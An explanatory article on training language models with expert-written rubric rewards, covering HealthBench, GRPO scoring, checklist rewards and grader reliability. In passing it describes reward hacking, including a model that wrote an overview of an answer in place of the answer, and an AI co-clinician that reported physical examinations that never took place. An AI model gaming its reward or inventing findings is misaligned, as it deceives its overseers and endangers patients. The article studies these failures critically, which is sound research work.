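# Expert-written rubrics as rewards: what happens when expert judgment is broken into items

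## What is a rubric reward, and how is it computed?

A rubric is a list of weighted criteria for grading answers to one prompt or one kind of prompt. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, traces the idea to educational measurement. Developers of large language models now use rubrics in benchmarks, to measure how well a finished model answers, and in training. In training, each answer's rubric score is a single number called the *rubric reward*, and training adjusts the model to raise it.

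An expert, such as a physician, writes criteria for what a good answer should contain and what it must not contain. A language model, the *grader*, then reads each new answer and decides which criteria it meets. Writing the criteria is slow, but the expert does it only once, and the grader can apply them to as many answers as a training run produces. The resulting score may not reflect what the expert would have thought of the answer.

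### Answers with a key and answers without one

A program can easily check some kinds of answers. It can compare a model's answer to 17 times 23 with 391, or run a function the model wrote on test cases. But if a parent asks for medical advice about a small child's fever, two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, so a program can't check them by comparing them with a stored solution. Chen and colleagues call this the verification gap of open-ended tasks.

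The gap matters because of how reinforcement learning works. The model in training (the *policy*) produces an answer, a scoring function turns the answer into a number, and the training algorithm adjusts the policy to make high-scoring answers more likely. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the usual objective as the expected reward minus a penalty for drifting too far from a fixed reference model. The objective includes nothing else, so a quality that the scoring function does not register has no direct effect on the policy. If the policy can raise the score without improving the answer, training will tend to push it to do so, an outcome researchers call *reward hacking*.

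When a task has an answer key or a test, the scoring function can be a program that returns 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. This is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, and it has worked well for mathematics and code. For other tasks, developers long relied on a reward model, a second network that learns from many pairs of answers which one people prefer. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) object that such models tend to pick up superficial features of the preferred answers, such as length and formatting, and need large numbers of comparisons. A developer can also ask a language model for just a rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues place rubrics between verifiable rewards and preference-based reward models because the criteria are explicit, like test cases, but can cover qualities that test cases can't check.

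Many rubric-based training runs use group relative policy optimization (GRPO). The policy writes several answers to the same prompt, and the grader scores each one. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and, in the usual version, divides by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers that score above the average more probable and those below it less probable. An answer with a reward of 0.4 is therefore reinforced if the group averages 0.2 but discouraged if it averages 0.6. If every answer gets the same reward, the rewards for that prompt don't change the policy. Gunjal and colleagues used GRPO with 16 answers per prompt from Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and GPT-4o-mini as the grader.

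### HealthBench

Most of the evidence on expert-written rubrics concerns HealthBench, a collection OpenAI released in 2025. It contains 5,000 health conversations, each of which ends where a model has to reply and has a rubric written by physicians. Liu and Liu (2025), in *Dissecting HealthBench*, put the number of physicians at 262, from 60 countries. They also note that 85% of the conversations are in English and that most are synthetic, so they may lack the odd phrasing and changes of subject typical of real patients.

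A criterion in HealthBench is a short statement about the reply, with a point value that can be any nonzero number from -10 to 10 (Farrow, Li and colleagues, *When Rubrics Fail*, 2026). The value is positive if the statement describes something the physicians wanted to see and negative if it describes something they didn't. *On Predicting the Post-training Potential of Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) gives the example of a conversation in which an emergency physician asks about supraglottic airways (devices that keep the airway open from above the vocal cords). Its rubric has ten criteria, some positive and some negative. To make a deliberately bad reply, the researchers let the reply break just one of them, for instance by wrongly claiming that vasopressin should replace epinephrine. Only someone who knew the subject would have thought to write down such a narrow point.

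Each of these criteria applies to a single prompt. HealthBench also has 34 *consensus criteria*, general statements reused across prompts where physicians agreed they applied. They cover behaviour such as directing emergencies to care, asking for missing context and hedging where the evidence is uncertain. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) found only 30 distinct wordings among the 34, because a few share the same text. The benchmark also includes 60,896 physician verdicts on whether a reply met one of these criteria. These verdicts came from 186 of the 262 physicians, and researchers can use them to compare experts with each other and with a grader.

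The documentation for Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, the UK AI Security Institute's version of the benchmark, lists 39% of the criteria under completeness, 33% under accuracy, 16% under context awareness, 8% under communication and 4% under instruction following. The conversations fall into seven themes, the largest being global health (21.9%) and responding under uncertainty (21.4%). The consensus criteria cover 3,671 of the 5,000 conversations.

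Published counts of HealthBench's criteria differ, probably because some criteria are repeated across prompts. Liu and Liu, like most descriptions, give 48,562. Another count gives 8,053 consensus criteria and 49,184 prompt-specific ones, for a total of 57,237. National Law Review's *HealthBench* describes the 48,562 as unique criteria, which suggests that each wording was counted once, however many prompts use it. The larger total seems to be a count of rubric lines, with a consensus criterion counted again for every prompt that uses it. If so, some prompt-specific lines must repeat too, since 49,184 is already more than 48,562. The averages fit this reading. Farrow and colleagues report a mean of 11.45 criteria per question, which gives about 57,250 for 5,000 questions. The smaller total gives a mean of only 9.7, which fits less well with the median of 11 that *ClinConsensus* (2026), a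 paper on a Chinese medical benchmark, reports for HealthBench. The larger count is the relevant one for computing a reward, because the grader has to judge every line of every rubric.

HealthBench began as a benchmark, and most studies still use it that way, but developers can also train on it. Gunjal and colleagues set aside 1,000 of its prompts for testing and trained on about 3,500 of the others, in one run using the physicians' own rubrics as the reward. For their main medical training set, GPT-4o wrote the rubrics, working from a reference answer that stood in for the expert.

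### From verdicts to one number

To grade a reply, HealthBench first makes a separate call to the grader, originally OpenAI's GPT-4.1, for each criterion. The grader receives the conversation, the reply and a single criterion, and returns true or false. A reply to a prompt with eleven criteria needs eleven calls, and the grader never has to rate the reply as a whole. *HealthBench-Psych* (Flathers, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes this procedure and reused the original grading prompt on the mental-health conversations.

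The verdicts then have to become a number. *Explicit aggregation* does this by arithmetic. Write w₁ to wₖ for the weights of the k criteria, and c₁ to cₖ for the verdicts, each 1 if the answer meets the criterion and 0 if it does not. Gunjal and colleagues define the reward as

r = (w₁c₁ + w₂c₂ + … + wₖcₖ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The division puts scores from long and short rubrics on the same scale, from 0 for an answer that meets none of the criteria to 1 for an answer that meets all of them.

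A verifiable reward is the simplest case of this formula. The rubric has one criterion, "the answer matches the key", with a weight of 1, so r is 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. Gunjal and colleagues use this case to show that rubric rewards generalize verifiable ones. This is correct as algebra, but the two rewards share only the form of the calculation. In the one-criterion case, a program computes c₁, and anyone can rerun it and get the same result. In a medical rubric, a language model sets each c by judging whether the response meets a criterion such as "explains when to seek urgent care", and someone has had to choose the weights.

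If the formula's denominator included HealthBench's negative weights, a perfect answer could score well above 1, and a rubric whose penalties outweigh its rewards would rank answers in reverse order. HealthBench avoids this by dividing by the positive points alone, so a penalty lowers the score only when the answer triggers it. Gunjal and colleagues instead rewrite each penalty, which they call a pitfall, as a positive statement, such as "the response avoids misinformation", and give it a positive weight. Such an item is an *absence-based* criterion because it rewards an answer for leaving something out, whereas a *presence-based* criterion rewards an answer for containing something.

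In *implicit aggregation*, the grader weighs the criteria itself. It receives the question, the answer and the whole rubric, which uses labels such as "Essential" or "Optional" instead of numerical weights. It returns one overall rating from 1 to 10, which the developer rescales to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to tune weights, and the grader can let one terrible mistake decide the rating. However, no one can tell afterwards how much any single criterion contributed. Implicit aggregation gave the best results overall in the experiments of Gunjal and colleagues.

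### One answer, two scores

An invented rubric for the question about the child's fever shows how much the treatment of penalties changes the number. It has four criteria:

- names the warning signs that call for urgent care: +10
- asks for the child's weight before suggesting a dose: +5
- uses plain language: +3
- recommends aspirin: -8

(The aspirin is realistic. One of the error cases that Farrow and colleagues put to clinicians was advice to give a child aspirin, and the reviewers objected because of Reye's syndrome, a dangerous reaction.)

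An answer that names the warning signs, uses plain language, omits the child's weight and recommends aspirin gets 10 + 3 - 8 = 5 points. The positive criteria add up to 18, so by HealthBench's rule the answer scores 5/18, or 0.28. Rephrasing the aspirin criterion as "avoids recommending aspirin", worth +8, raises the available points to 26. The same answer now earns 13 points, because it loses only the credit for avoiding aspirin, and scores 13/26, or 0.50.

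Under the second rule, an empty answer earns 8/26, or 0.31, because it doesn't recommend aspirin. That is more than the flawed answer earns under the first rule. The weights that Gunjal and colleagues use have the same problem. They set an essential criterion at 1.0, an important one at 0.7, an optional one at 0.3 and a pitfall at 0.9. In a rubric with one criterion of each sort, an empty answer scores 0.9/2.9, also 0.31, for avoiding the pitfall.

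With GRPO, the second rule doesn't necessarily train a model to say nothing, as a group of four answers shows. The last column gives the value the algorithm would use, after subtracting the group's mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

| Answer | Points (penalty counts against) | Score out of 18 | Score out of 26 (avoided penalty earns credit) | Value used by GRPO, either rule |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
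| Warning signs and child's weight, no aspirin | 15 | 0.83 | 0.88 | +1.52 |
| Warning signs, plain language, aspirin | 5 | 0.28 | 0.50 | +0.17 |
| Empty | 0 | 0.00 | 0.31 | -0.51 |
| Plain language, aspirin | -5 | -0.28 | 0.12 | -1.18 |

The last column is the same for both rules, as it would be for any rubric. The second rule adds the same constant to every answer's points and divides by a larger total. Subtracting the group's mean removes the constant, and dividing by its standard deviation removes the scaling. If the developer only subtracts the mean, the answers keep their order, but the second rule shrinks every difference to 18/26 of its size, so prompts with heavy penalties change the policy less.

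Clipping, which raises negative scores to zero, does change the comparison. If each answer in the table is clipped, the score of -0.28 becomes 0. The bare recommendation of aspirin then ties with the empty answer, so training no longer favours giving no answer over giving a harmful one. HealthBench, as Flathers and colleagues describe it, averages a model's scores over all conversations and clips only the average, so one very bad reply still lowers the result. LiveMedBench, another medical benchmark with rubrics, clips each case separately, according to the formula in *Are We Grading Properly?* (Dixit and Hosseini, 2026). A developer who turns either benchmark into a reward has to decide again whether to clip the scores of single answers.

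The two rules also affect how to read a score. Here, an answer that tells a parent to give a child aspirin earns a reward of 0.50, which suggests a half-decent answer. Even under HealthBench's rule, scores need interpreting. Inspect Evals lists a score of 0.13 for physicians who wrote replies without help from AI and 0.49 for OpenAI's models of April 2025. The physicians' replies may have been poor, or they may have been short and omitted much that the rubrics reward. The score alone can't distinguish these explanations because it measures *coverage*, the share of the available points that an answer earns.

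### Where judgment may be lost

Shan and Shao divide a rubric reward into the criteria, the evaluator that scores an answer against them, and the rule that combines the scores. The reward reflects a physician's opinion of the answer only if all three parts preserve it.

Some of an expert's judgment may never reach the criteria. A physician reading an answer can object to anything in it, including a mistake nobody foresaw, but a rubric covers only what its writers anticipated and could put into words. Farrow and colleagues describe two answers that differ only in that one gives a hundred times the safe dose, and the rubric scores don't distinguish between them. Knowing medicine also doesn't make someone an expert in measurement. Dixit and Hosseini accept that a criterion may be clinically correct because a physician wrote it, but say this doesn't make it a valid measuring instrument.

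The grader may then give the wrong verdict, or one that another grader would not give. Flathers and colleagues had three models grade identical replies from 20 systems. The three ranked the systems almost identically but differed in strictness. Gemini 2.5 Flash's scores averaged 0.077 above the overall mean of 0.524, and Claude Haiku 4.5's averaged 0.045 below it. Uniform strictness is less of a concern for training, because GRPO subtracts the group's average score, which removes any shift that affects every answer in the group equally. Errors that favour one answer over others in the group remain, and the policy can learn to produce whatever causes them.

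The final step is adding up the points. *ClinConsensus* calls HealthBench's scoring compensatory, meaning that points earned on one line can make up for points lost on another. Even if a physician agreed with all four of the grader's verdicts in the fever example, the aspirin answer would still score higher than the empty page, because the warning signs earn 10 points and the aspirin loses 8. A physician looking at the whole answer might well say that no list of warning signs makes up for the aspirin.

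## What is gained by judging item by item?

Without a rubric, developers usually score open-ended answers with a reward model or with one overall rating from a language model. These methods lose expert judgment too, and the case for rubrics is that they lose less of it. A rating of 6 out of 10 doesn't show what the grader noticed, and a grader with little medical knowledge may have noticed only that the answer read well.

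### Training with rubrics or with single ratings

Gunjal and colleagues trained the same small model with several different rewards. They assembled about 20,000 prompts each in medicine and science, and had OpenAI models write a rubric for each prompt. Two of the baseline rewards were a grader's ratings from 1 to 10, one given without a reference answer and the other with a reference answer by an expert or a stronger model. They tested the medical models on HealthBench and the science models on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice questions.

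Implicit aggregation beat the bare rating by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond in relative terms, but it beat the reference-guided rating only slightly. Gunjal and colleagues attribute the weaker results of explicit aggregation to brittle fixed weights. They also found that using the same four general criteria for every prompt, such as conciseness and freedom from factual errors, did worse than using rubrics written for each question.

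Their smaller experiment, which used HealthBench's own prompts, shows more clearly where the gains came from. All three rubric rewards in the table use implicit aggregation.

| What the model learned from | HealthBench score |
| --- | --- |
| Expert answers, as text to imitate | 20.4% |
| Bare rating | 23.9% |
| Rating by a grader that sees a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric that a model wrote without the reference answer | 32.0% |
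| Rubric that physicians wrote | 34.8% |
| Rubric that a model wrote from the reference answer | 35.9% |

Compared with the bare rating, a rubric with no expert input added 8.1 points, and a reference answer with no rubric added 7.8. Using both added 12.0, less than the sum of the two gains, so their benefits seem to overlap. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric reward significantly surpasses the reference-guided rating, but the difference in the table is 0.3 points.

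Physicians' rubrics worked no better for training than rubrics a model wrote from a reference answer, even though the test also used physicians' rubrics. The 1.1-point difference probably means little, since Gunjal and colleagues elsewhere report 37.2% for what looks like the same setup as the 35.9% run, and two runs can apparently differ by more than a point. One good answer written by a physician may be about as useful for training as a physician's rubric, at least for a model of this size.

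Some parts of the rubric did not improve the score. Removing the labels that mark criteria as essential or optional raised it from 37.2% with the full rubric to 38.8%, and removing the pitfalls left it unchanged. Keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. Gunjal and colleagues suspect that the pitfalls were too vague to catch real errors, because predicting how a model will go wrong takes clinical experience.

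The 31% gain on HealthBench is less convincing than the 7% gain on GPQA-Diamond. HealthBench awards points for meeting criteria, as the reward does, and GPT-4o-mini graded the answers in both training and testing. A policy that had only learned what this grader accepts would therefore improve on both the reward and the benchmark. GPQA-Diamond avoids this problem because it has an answer key.

With the most successful reward, the grader saw the items but made one judgment of the whole answer. Some of the benefit may therefore come from telling the grader what to look for, and not from scoring each item separately.

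### Checklists against reward models

*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) tested separate scoring on ordinary user requests. For each of 130,000 requests from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, a 72-billion-parameter model read several answers of varying quality and wrote a checklist of the ways an answer could fail. A model trained with these checklists did better than one trained with checklists drawn from the request alone on two of three benchmarks, and equally well on the third.

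The same large model then scored two answers to each request on each item from 0 to 100, averaging 25 scores per item. Where a program could check an item, such as whether a certain word appears, the researchers averaged in the program's result. The answer with the higher weighted average became the preferred one. The researchers then trained a 7-billion-parameter model on these pairs with direct preference optimization, which makes the preferred answer more likely relative to the other one.

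Checklists were the only reward in the comparison that improved the model on all five benchmarks. The most informative baseline used the same large grader, the same 25 samples and nearly the same prompt, but no checklist. On InFoBench, which measures how many of a request's requirements an answer meets, the starting model scored 78.1. Training without the checklist lowered this to 76.1, and training with it raised it to 84.1. On FollowBench, the share of requests with every constraint satisfied fell from 71.4% to 70.3% without the checklist and rose to 75.3% with it. Programs account for part of that difference, but the checklist still reached 73.8% without them.

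One example shows how a checklist can help a grader. A user asked for a Spanish translation of a greeting. Without a checklist, the grader gave 100 to both a correct translation and a garbled string in several scripts. With the checklist, which included an item on whether the translation was accurate and complete, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled string 0.

The paper's title overstates the result, though. On AlpacaEval, a reward model called Skywork had a win rate of 44.8%, against 36.2% for checklists, and it was also slightly ahead on Arena-Hard. Both benchmarks compare whole answers to everyday requests. Checklists did best against reward models on the benchmarks that count satisfied constraints, so here too the reward seems to work best when the test resembles it. Training with checklists still raised the AlpacaEval win rate from the starting model's 33.5%, whereas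 training with the grader alone lowered it to 28.8%.

RewardBench tests whether a scorer picks the answer people prefer out of two. On its safety questions, checklist scores were right 71.4% of the time, while the two reward models were right 93.0% and 90.5% of the time. The reward models were also well ahead on reasoning. A scorer can therefore be worse at choosing between answers and still train a better model on some tasks. Viswanathan and colleagues point to earlier studies with similar findings, and one of their examples suggests a reason. When two answers each used the word "dense" correctly in a sentence, the reward model Skywork gave them 33.1 and 8.0, while the checklist grader gave both about 97. Training on Skywork's scores would teach the model to prefer one wording for no good reason.

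In early runs with their checklists, the model sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer itself, a case of reward hacking. To correct this, the researchers added an item to every checklist requiring the answer to address the request directly, without unnecessary material.

### A small amount of expert judgment

The criteria in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026) came from experts' judgments, unlike those checklists, which no expert wrote. The researchers, who work at the investment company Vanguard, trained a small model to rewrite a user's question so that a search system finds the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. Their reasons became four weighted criteria: whether the rewrite kept the user's intent (0.35), kept the important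 names and numbers (0.25), made the question more specific (0.25) and was well formed (0.15). A language model scored each criterion from 0 to 2, and the researchers checked these scores against experts' grades before using them in training.

Their argument for rubrics concerns groups of tied answers, from which GRPO learns nothing. With a reward of only 0 or 1, such groups are common. If each of G answers succeeds independently with probability p, the chance that all of them succeed or all fail is

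pᴳ + (1 − p)ᴳ

If a model writes eight answers to a prompt and each has a 10% chance of success, there is a 43% chance that all eight fail. The model therefore often learns nothing from a hard prompt, even when some of the failed answers are better than others. A score built from several graded criteria can distinguish between them.

In the experiment, a reward of 1 for finding the answer and 0 for missing it gave unequal rewards in 6.5% of groups. A finer measure of search success raised this to 41.4%, and adding the rubric raised it to 44.6%. But with the finer measure alone, the right passage appeared among the first three results for 71.94% of questions, about the same as the 71.91% when the system searched for the user's original question. With the rubric, the figure was 74.00%, so the criteria themselves seem to have helped, beyond making rewards differ more often. Three runs that gave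 the rubric different shares of the reward ended between 73.62% and 74.00%, so the result didn't depend on one particular share.

Bansal and colleagues report a gain of up to 6% over training with the all-or-nothing reward, but that training had made the rewriter worse than no rewriting at all. Compared with the original questions, the gain is about two percentage points. Two other language models, which had not seen the rubric, also rated the final answers from 1 to 10, and the average rating rose by about 0.12. The increase is small, but it makes it less likely that the rewriter had only learned to score well with its own grader.

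The study provides less evidence about finance than its motivation suggests. The training questions came from Natural Questions, a public dataset of general questions with known answers, and the search part of the reward checks whether a passage contains the known answer. A financial firm wouldn't have known answers to the questions where it most needs experts.

### Reliability and validity

A scoring method is *reliable* if different graders give an answer the same score, and *valid* if the score tracks the quality it is meant to measure. The criterion "contains at least 300 words" would be almost perfectly reliable, but it is a poor measure of medical quality. Reliability still matters, because a score that depends heavily on the grader can't track quality closely. The evidence that rubrics improve reliability is mixed but often good, and there is less evidence that they improve validity.

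Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), mostly at Google Research, report that their own system, RubricsTree, agreed with a panel of six experts much more closely than an earlier method that rates answers on general principles. RubricsTree has more than 100 yes-or-no criteria for health advice, arranged in a tree that runs from broad abilities down to single checks. For each question, a language model selects the branches that apply. Each branch's weight is split equally among the branches below it, so nobody has to set weights by hand.

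Their main measure was the intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC). When several graders score the same answers, the scores vary partly because the answers differ and partly because the graders disagree. Roughly speaking,

ICC = variance between answers / (variance between answers + variance from disagreement)

An ICC of 1 means that all the variation in scores comes from the answers, and an ICC near 0 means that almost none does. There are several versions of the ICC. Zhang and colleagues used ICC3, which conventionally ignores a constant difference in strictness between graders. If a physician gives three answers 2, 5 and 8 and a language model gives them 1, 4 and 7, ICC3 is 1, while a version that counts that difference as disagreement gives 0.95. ICC3 suits GRPO, which also ignores constant differences.

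The ICC was 0.291 for the earlier method and 0.876 for RubricsTree. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement on categories beyond chance, was 0.431 and 0.787, respectively. These differences are large, but only one of the six experts was a physician, and the panel was only "mostly disjoint" from the people who had built the tree. A more basic limit is that kappa here measures agreement on single criteria, so the experts and the language model must have judged the same criteria. Their agreement shows that they interpreted those criteria similarly, but an expert who had never seen the tree might still have scored the whole answer differently.

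Another of their experiments comes closer to testing validity. They replaced users' health data with plausible but false values, which should make the resulting advice worse. RubricsTree lowered its score in at least 97% of cases in each of four question categories, while the earlier method did so in 48% to 58%. However, they say the earlier method doesn't cover whether advice fits the user's data, so much of the difference may come from RubricsTree having criteria for this kind of error, not from its yes-or-no format.

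Gunjal and colleagues ran a similar test with about 3,000 pairs of health answers. In each pair, physicians had approved one answer, and the other was a copy that a model had deliberately made worse. Grader models of every size picked the better answer more often when they had a rubric, and small ones improved the most. However, the best-performing rubrics were written from reference answers. These were probably the same approved answers, in which case the rubrics described the answer the graders were supposed to pick. Rubrics written without a reference answer are a fairer test, and they also beat having no rubric, though by a smaller margin.

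### What clinical examinations found

Medical educators have compared checklists with overall ratings for decades, mostly in the objective structured clinical examination (OSCE), where an examiner scores candidates as they go through a series of stations with standard problems, often with an actor as the patient. A checklist seems the obvious way to get examiners to agree.

Dankbaar, Stegers-Jager and colleagues (2014), in *Assessing the Assessment in Emergency Care Training*, found the opposite. They studied 144 junior doctors in the Netherlands who took a similar test at the end of a two-week emergency course. Each doctor treated one simulated patient. An examiner used a short checklist to mark whether critical decisions, such as giving oxygen, were correct and whether they were timely. The examiner also rated nine general skills and gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Eight examiners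 later independently scored videos of 22 of the doctors.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.30 for whether the decisions were correct and 0.39 for whether they were timely, but 0.50 for the overall rating. The researchers estimated that a dependable score would take 13 examiners for correctness and four for the overall rating. The checklist and the overall rating correlated at only 0.19, so a doctor who did well on one often didn't on the other. The researchers also talked to the examiners, who came from different specialties, and found that they disagreed about whether some items were relevant at all. Physicians disagree about the items in AI rubrics as well.

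The data from Dankbaar and colleagues don't quite support their conclusion that global ratings should generally replace checklists. The videos came from two cases in which the doctors had originally met an average of 92% and 96% of the checklist items. When nearly everyone meets nearly every item, candidates' scores vary little, and the ICC is low even if examiners seldom disagree. Low reliability also limits how strongly two measures can correlate. With ICCs of about 0.3 and 0.5, two measures of exactly the same skill would have an expected correlation of about 0.4 (the square root of the product of the ICCs) if their errors were independent. The observed correlation of 0.19 is still low, but it should be compared with 0.4 rather than 1.

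More recent evidence from a similar setting supports judging by item. In *Towards Conversational Medical AI with Eyes, Ears and a Voice* (Shah, Gusdorf and colleagues, 2026), ten resident physicians played patients in video consultations with a primary care physician or one of three AI systems, including Google's AI co-clinician and OpenAI's GPT-Realtime. After each consultation, the resident scored case-specific items from 0 to 2 and gave broad ratings from 1 to 5, for instance of how clearly the doctor explained things. In ten of the 20 cases, a second resident played the same patient, so the researchers could check whether the physicians, the co-clinician and GPT-Realtime ranked in the same order both times.

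They measured this with Kendall's tau-b, which is 1 if two rankings match, around 0 if they are unrelated and -1 if one reverses the other. The total of the case-specific items reached 0.915, and groups of these items ranged from 0.545 for triage to 0.878 for history taking. The broad ratings varied much more, from 0.862 for asking about family history to 0.144 for explaining clearly and -0.063 for addressing the patient's concerns.

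This comparison isn't quite fair to the broad ratings, because each was a single number while the item scores were sums. Adding up several noisy scores cancels some of the noise. If five items each have a reliability of 0.4 and their errors are independent, their total has a reliability of 5 × 0.4 / (1 + 4 × 0.4), or 0.77. The residents also held separate conversations, so some differences in ranking may reflect what the doctor or AI system did in each one.

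The best of the broad ratings did better than all but one group of items. It covered whether the doctor had asked about family history, which is easy to observe, while the worst relied on the grader's impression. In the Dutch study, ratings of communication were also the least reliable, with an ICC of 0.27. It may therefore matter more whether a behaviour is easy to observe than whether it appears on a checklist. Preparation probably matters as well. Shah and colleagues defined what each score meant for each item and had the graders score the same consultations and settle their differences before the study. The Dutch examiners had briefings and training as instructors but still disagreed about what belonged on the checklist.

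Older research mostly finds global ratings more valid than checklists. Dankbaar and colleagues cite findings that checklists often miss growing expertise. Checklists reward thoroughness, and a novice works through a problem thoroughly, whereas an experienced doctor may reach the right diagnosis after three questions. Dankbaar and colleagues' own study only weakly supports the advantage of global ratings. Scores on a separate knowledge test correlated 0.27 with the overall rating and 0.14 with the checklist, and with 142 doctors the difference could easily be due to chance.

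Shah and colleagues accept that global ratings did better in studies of medical trainees, but argue that this may not hold for AI. The physicians in their study spoke less fluently when they were less sure of a condition, so an examiner could learn something from how they spoke. The AI co-clinician stayed articulate and professional even when it left out important questions. On the broad ratings it came fairly close to the physicians, scoring 82% to their 90% for management plans. On the specific items for warning signs it scored 67% to their 87%, and in a case of depression it didn't properly screen for self-harm.

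That is a good reason to check an AI system's answers against specific items, even if an experienced examiner could do without them when judging a person. But the researchers found one of the most worrying failures by reviewing the recordings. The co-clinician sometimes reported the results of physical examinations that never took place, apparently because those results fitted the rest of the case.

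## Do rubric items state facts or make value judgments?

In the consultation study, graders were most consistent on items that anyone could observe, such as whether the doctor had asked about family history. Whether an answer mentions a warning sign is also a fact about the answer. But someone chose to include the warning sign in the rubric and decided how to phrase the item and how much of a mention would count. Those choices depend on what that person thinks matters in medical care, and a policy trained on the items learns those judgments along with the medical knowledge.

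### One item, four decisions

Suppose a man with chest pain that has spread to his left arm asks a model for advice, and a physician is writing a rubric for the reply. One item is "the emergency referral is stated clearly, not buried in text". Few doctors would object to this item, but turning the physician's concern into a verdict on the reply takes four decisions, and each can involve a value judgment.

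The physician first has to choose the item. A reply has many features, and a rubric has room for perhaps a dozen. A physician who includes the visibility of the referral but leaves out, say, the tone of the reply is judging that visibility matters more to this patient. *ClinConsensus* settled on exactly 30 criteria per case after a pilot in which rubrics with too few missed a case's core content and rubrics with too many spread the score over minor details.

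"Core" and "minor" are judgments of importance that other physicians may not share. When physicians wrote their own answers to 285 of the cases and a separate group of physicians graded them, the answers met an average of only 10.2 of the 30 criteria. The gap is large enough to suggest that the rubric writers listed many points other physicians don't consider necessary, although physicians write briefly and some would probably agree that an omitted point was worth making.

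The physician must also put the concern into words. "Buried" implies that something has gone wrong. A neutral wording would be that the referral comes after several paragraphs. Shan and Shao point out that criteria act as prompts for the grader, so their wording and formatting can change the scores. For example, a plain sentence at the end of a long reply is clear without being prominent, so the choice between "clearly" and "prominently" could change the score, even though the two words may seem interchangeable to the writer.

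Rubric writers also have to decide how fully a reply must satisfy an item to count as "met". Suppose the reply says, "This may be serious, and you should think about getting it looked at." Under the grading prompt in *NPCBench* (2026), a benchmark on a cancer of the upper throat, the grader must accept any clinically equivalent wording but fail an answer that is vague or only partly meets a requirement. This reply would probably fail. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) instead uses a scale from 1 to 5 for recognising emergencies. A reply that misses an obvious emergency gets 1, and a reply that recognises the seriousness but doesn't recommend a suitable route to care gets 2, as this one would.

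The fourth decision is hard to notice because it concerns what the rubric leaves out. A firm instruction to call an ambulance helps someone having a heart attack, but it can give someone with a strained muscle a frightening and expensive night in hospital. The physician could have added a rival item, such as "does not recommend emergency care without good reason". Without one, a model that sends everyone to hospital loses no points. In their list of clinically relevant errors, Farrow and colleagues include both over-triage, which means urging immediate care for something that doesn't need it, and under-triage, which means advising a patient to wait when they need care. (The weights express a further judgment, about how much each item matters compared with the others.)

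### Making the item countable

A rubric writer might try to remove the judgment by replacing the item with a rule such as "the first sentence says to call an ambulance". Checking the item is then almost entirely factual, so two graders with different ideas about good medicine and good writing would nearly always reach the same verdict.

Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues (2026) give instructions for this kind of rewriting in *Benchmarking Frontier LLMs on Arabic Cultural and Sociolinguistic Knowledge*. They had native speakers of Egyptian and Iraqi Arabic write rubrics about dialect and culture. Each criterion had to test one thing and contain everything the grader needed to check it. To meet the second requirement, "mentions the capital of Canada" would have to become "mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa."

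Whether a referral belongs in the first sentence depends on what people consider important, unlike whether Ottawa is the capital of Canada. Some possible replies would be scored differently under the rule than under the original item.

| Reply | "Stated clearly, not buried" | "First sentence says to call an ambulance" |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Call an ambulance now." | Met | Met |
| "I'm sorry, that sounds frightening. Call an ambulance now." | Met | Not met |
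| An opening sentence of 80 words with the instruction in the middle | Not met | Met |
| "Get someone to drive you to hospital now", to a patient in a village with no ambulance | Met | Not met |

The rule penalizes a moment of sympathy in the second reply and the better advice in the fourth. A physician who adopts it anyway has judged that agreement among graders is worth these mistakes. That may well be right, especially in training, where a policy can exploit a vague item. But the physician is still making a value judgment, once, when choosing the rule, instead of leaving it to the grader each time. Readers are also less likely to notice the judgment in an item that uses "first sentence" than in one that uses "clearly."

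An item with a number in it can also contain an unstated value judgment. *RubricRAG* (2026) reproduces a rubric that a language model wrote about complications of childbirth at a remote health post. One item concerns advice to wait "beyond 1-2 hours" for complications to resolve. The number makes the item easier to check, but the rubric gives no reason why two hours should be acceptable and three should not. Another item lists heavy bleeding as a reason for emergency transfer, and in that case even one hour would be too long to wait.

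### Thick concepts and mixed claims

Words like "buried" express what Bernard Williams called *thick* concepts in *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985). His examples include treachery, brutality and courage. Whether a thick concept applies depends on what the world is like, so people can apply it wrongly, but applying it usually involves an evaluation too. Words like "good" and "wrong" evaluate a thing but describe little about it. Rubrics contain both kinds of word. Under one item in the *RubricRAG* example, an answer earns credit if it "acknowledges uncertainty where appropriate", and "appropriate" leaves nearly the whole evaluation to the grader.

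A physician might try to split a thick term into a description ("the referral comes after the second paragraph") and a verdict ("and that is bad"), supplying the verdict in advance so that the grader checks only the description. The ambulance rule is an attempt to do this.

Hilary Putnam argued in *The Collapse of the Fact/Value Dichotomy* (2002) that such splits generally fail. One of his main examples was "cruel". He argued that people can't tell which new cases are cruel unless they can take up the point of view from which cruelty matters, and that a purely descriptive substitute won't pick out the same cases. Similarly, a grader using the table has to know that the item about burying the referral is there because a frightened person may read quickly and stop early, in order to see that an 80-word sentence buries the referral but a sympathetic opening doesn't.

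Putnam's argument is compatible with a description that works well enough in practice. For example, a hospital could find out how far patients read and set the rule accordingly. But if he is right, language models should have most trouble with criteria that depend on an insider's sense of what matters. Abdoli and colleagues found such a pattern when they compared the scores of five grader models with those of native speakers. All five were further from the human scores on cultural tasks than on linguistic ones, by 1.8 to 4.8 percentage points. The models failed mainly on implicit criteria, which required them to judge as a native speaker would instead of looking for particular words. However, only one native speaker graded each answer, so some of the difference may reflect that person's quirks.

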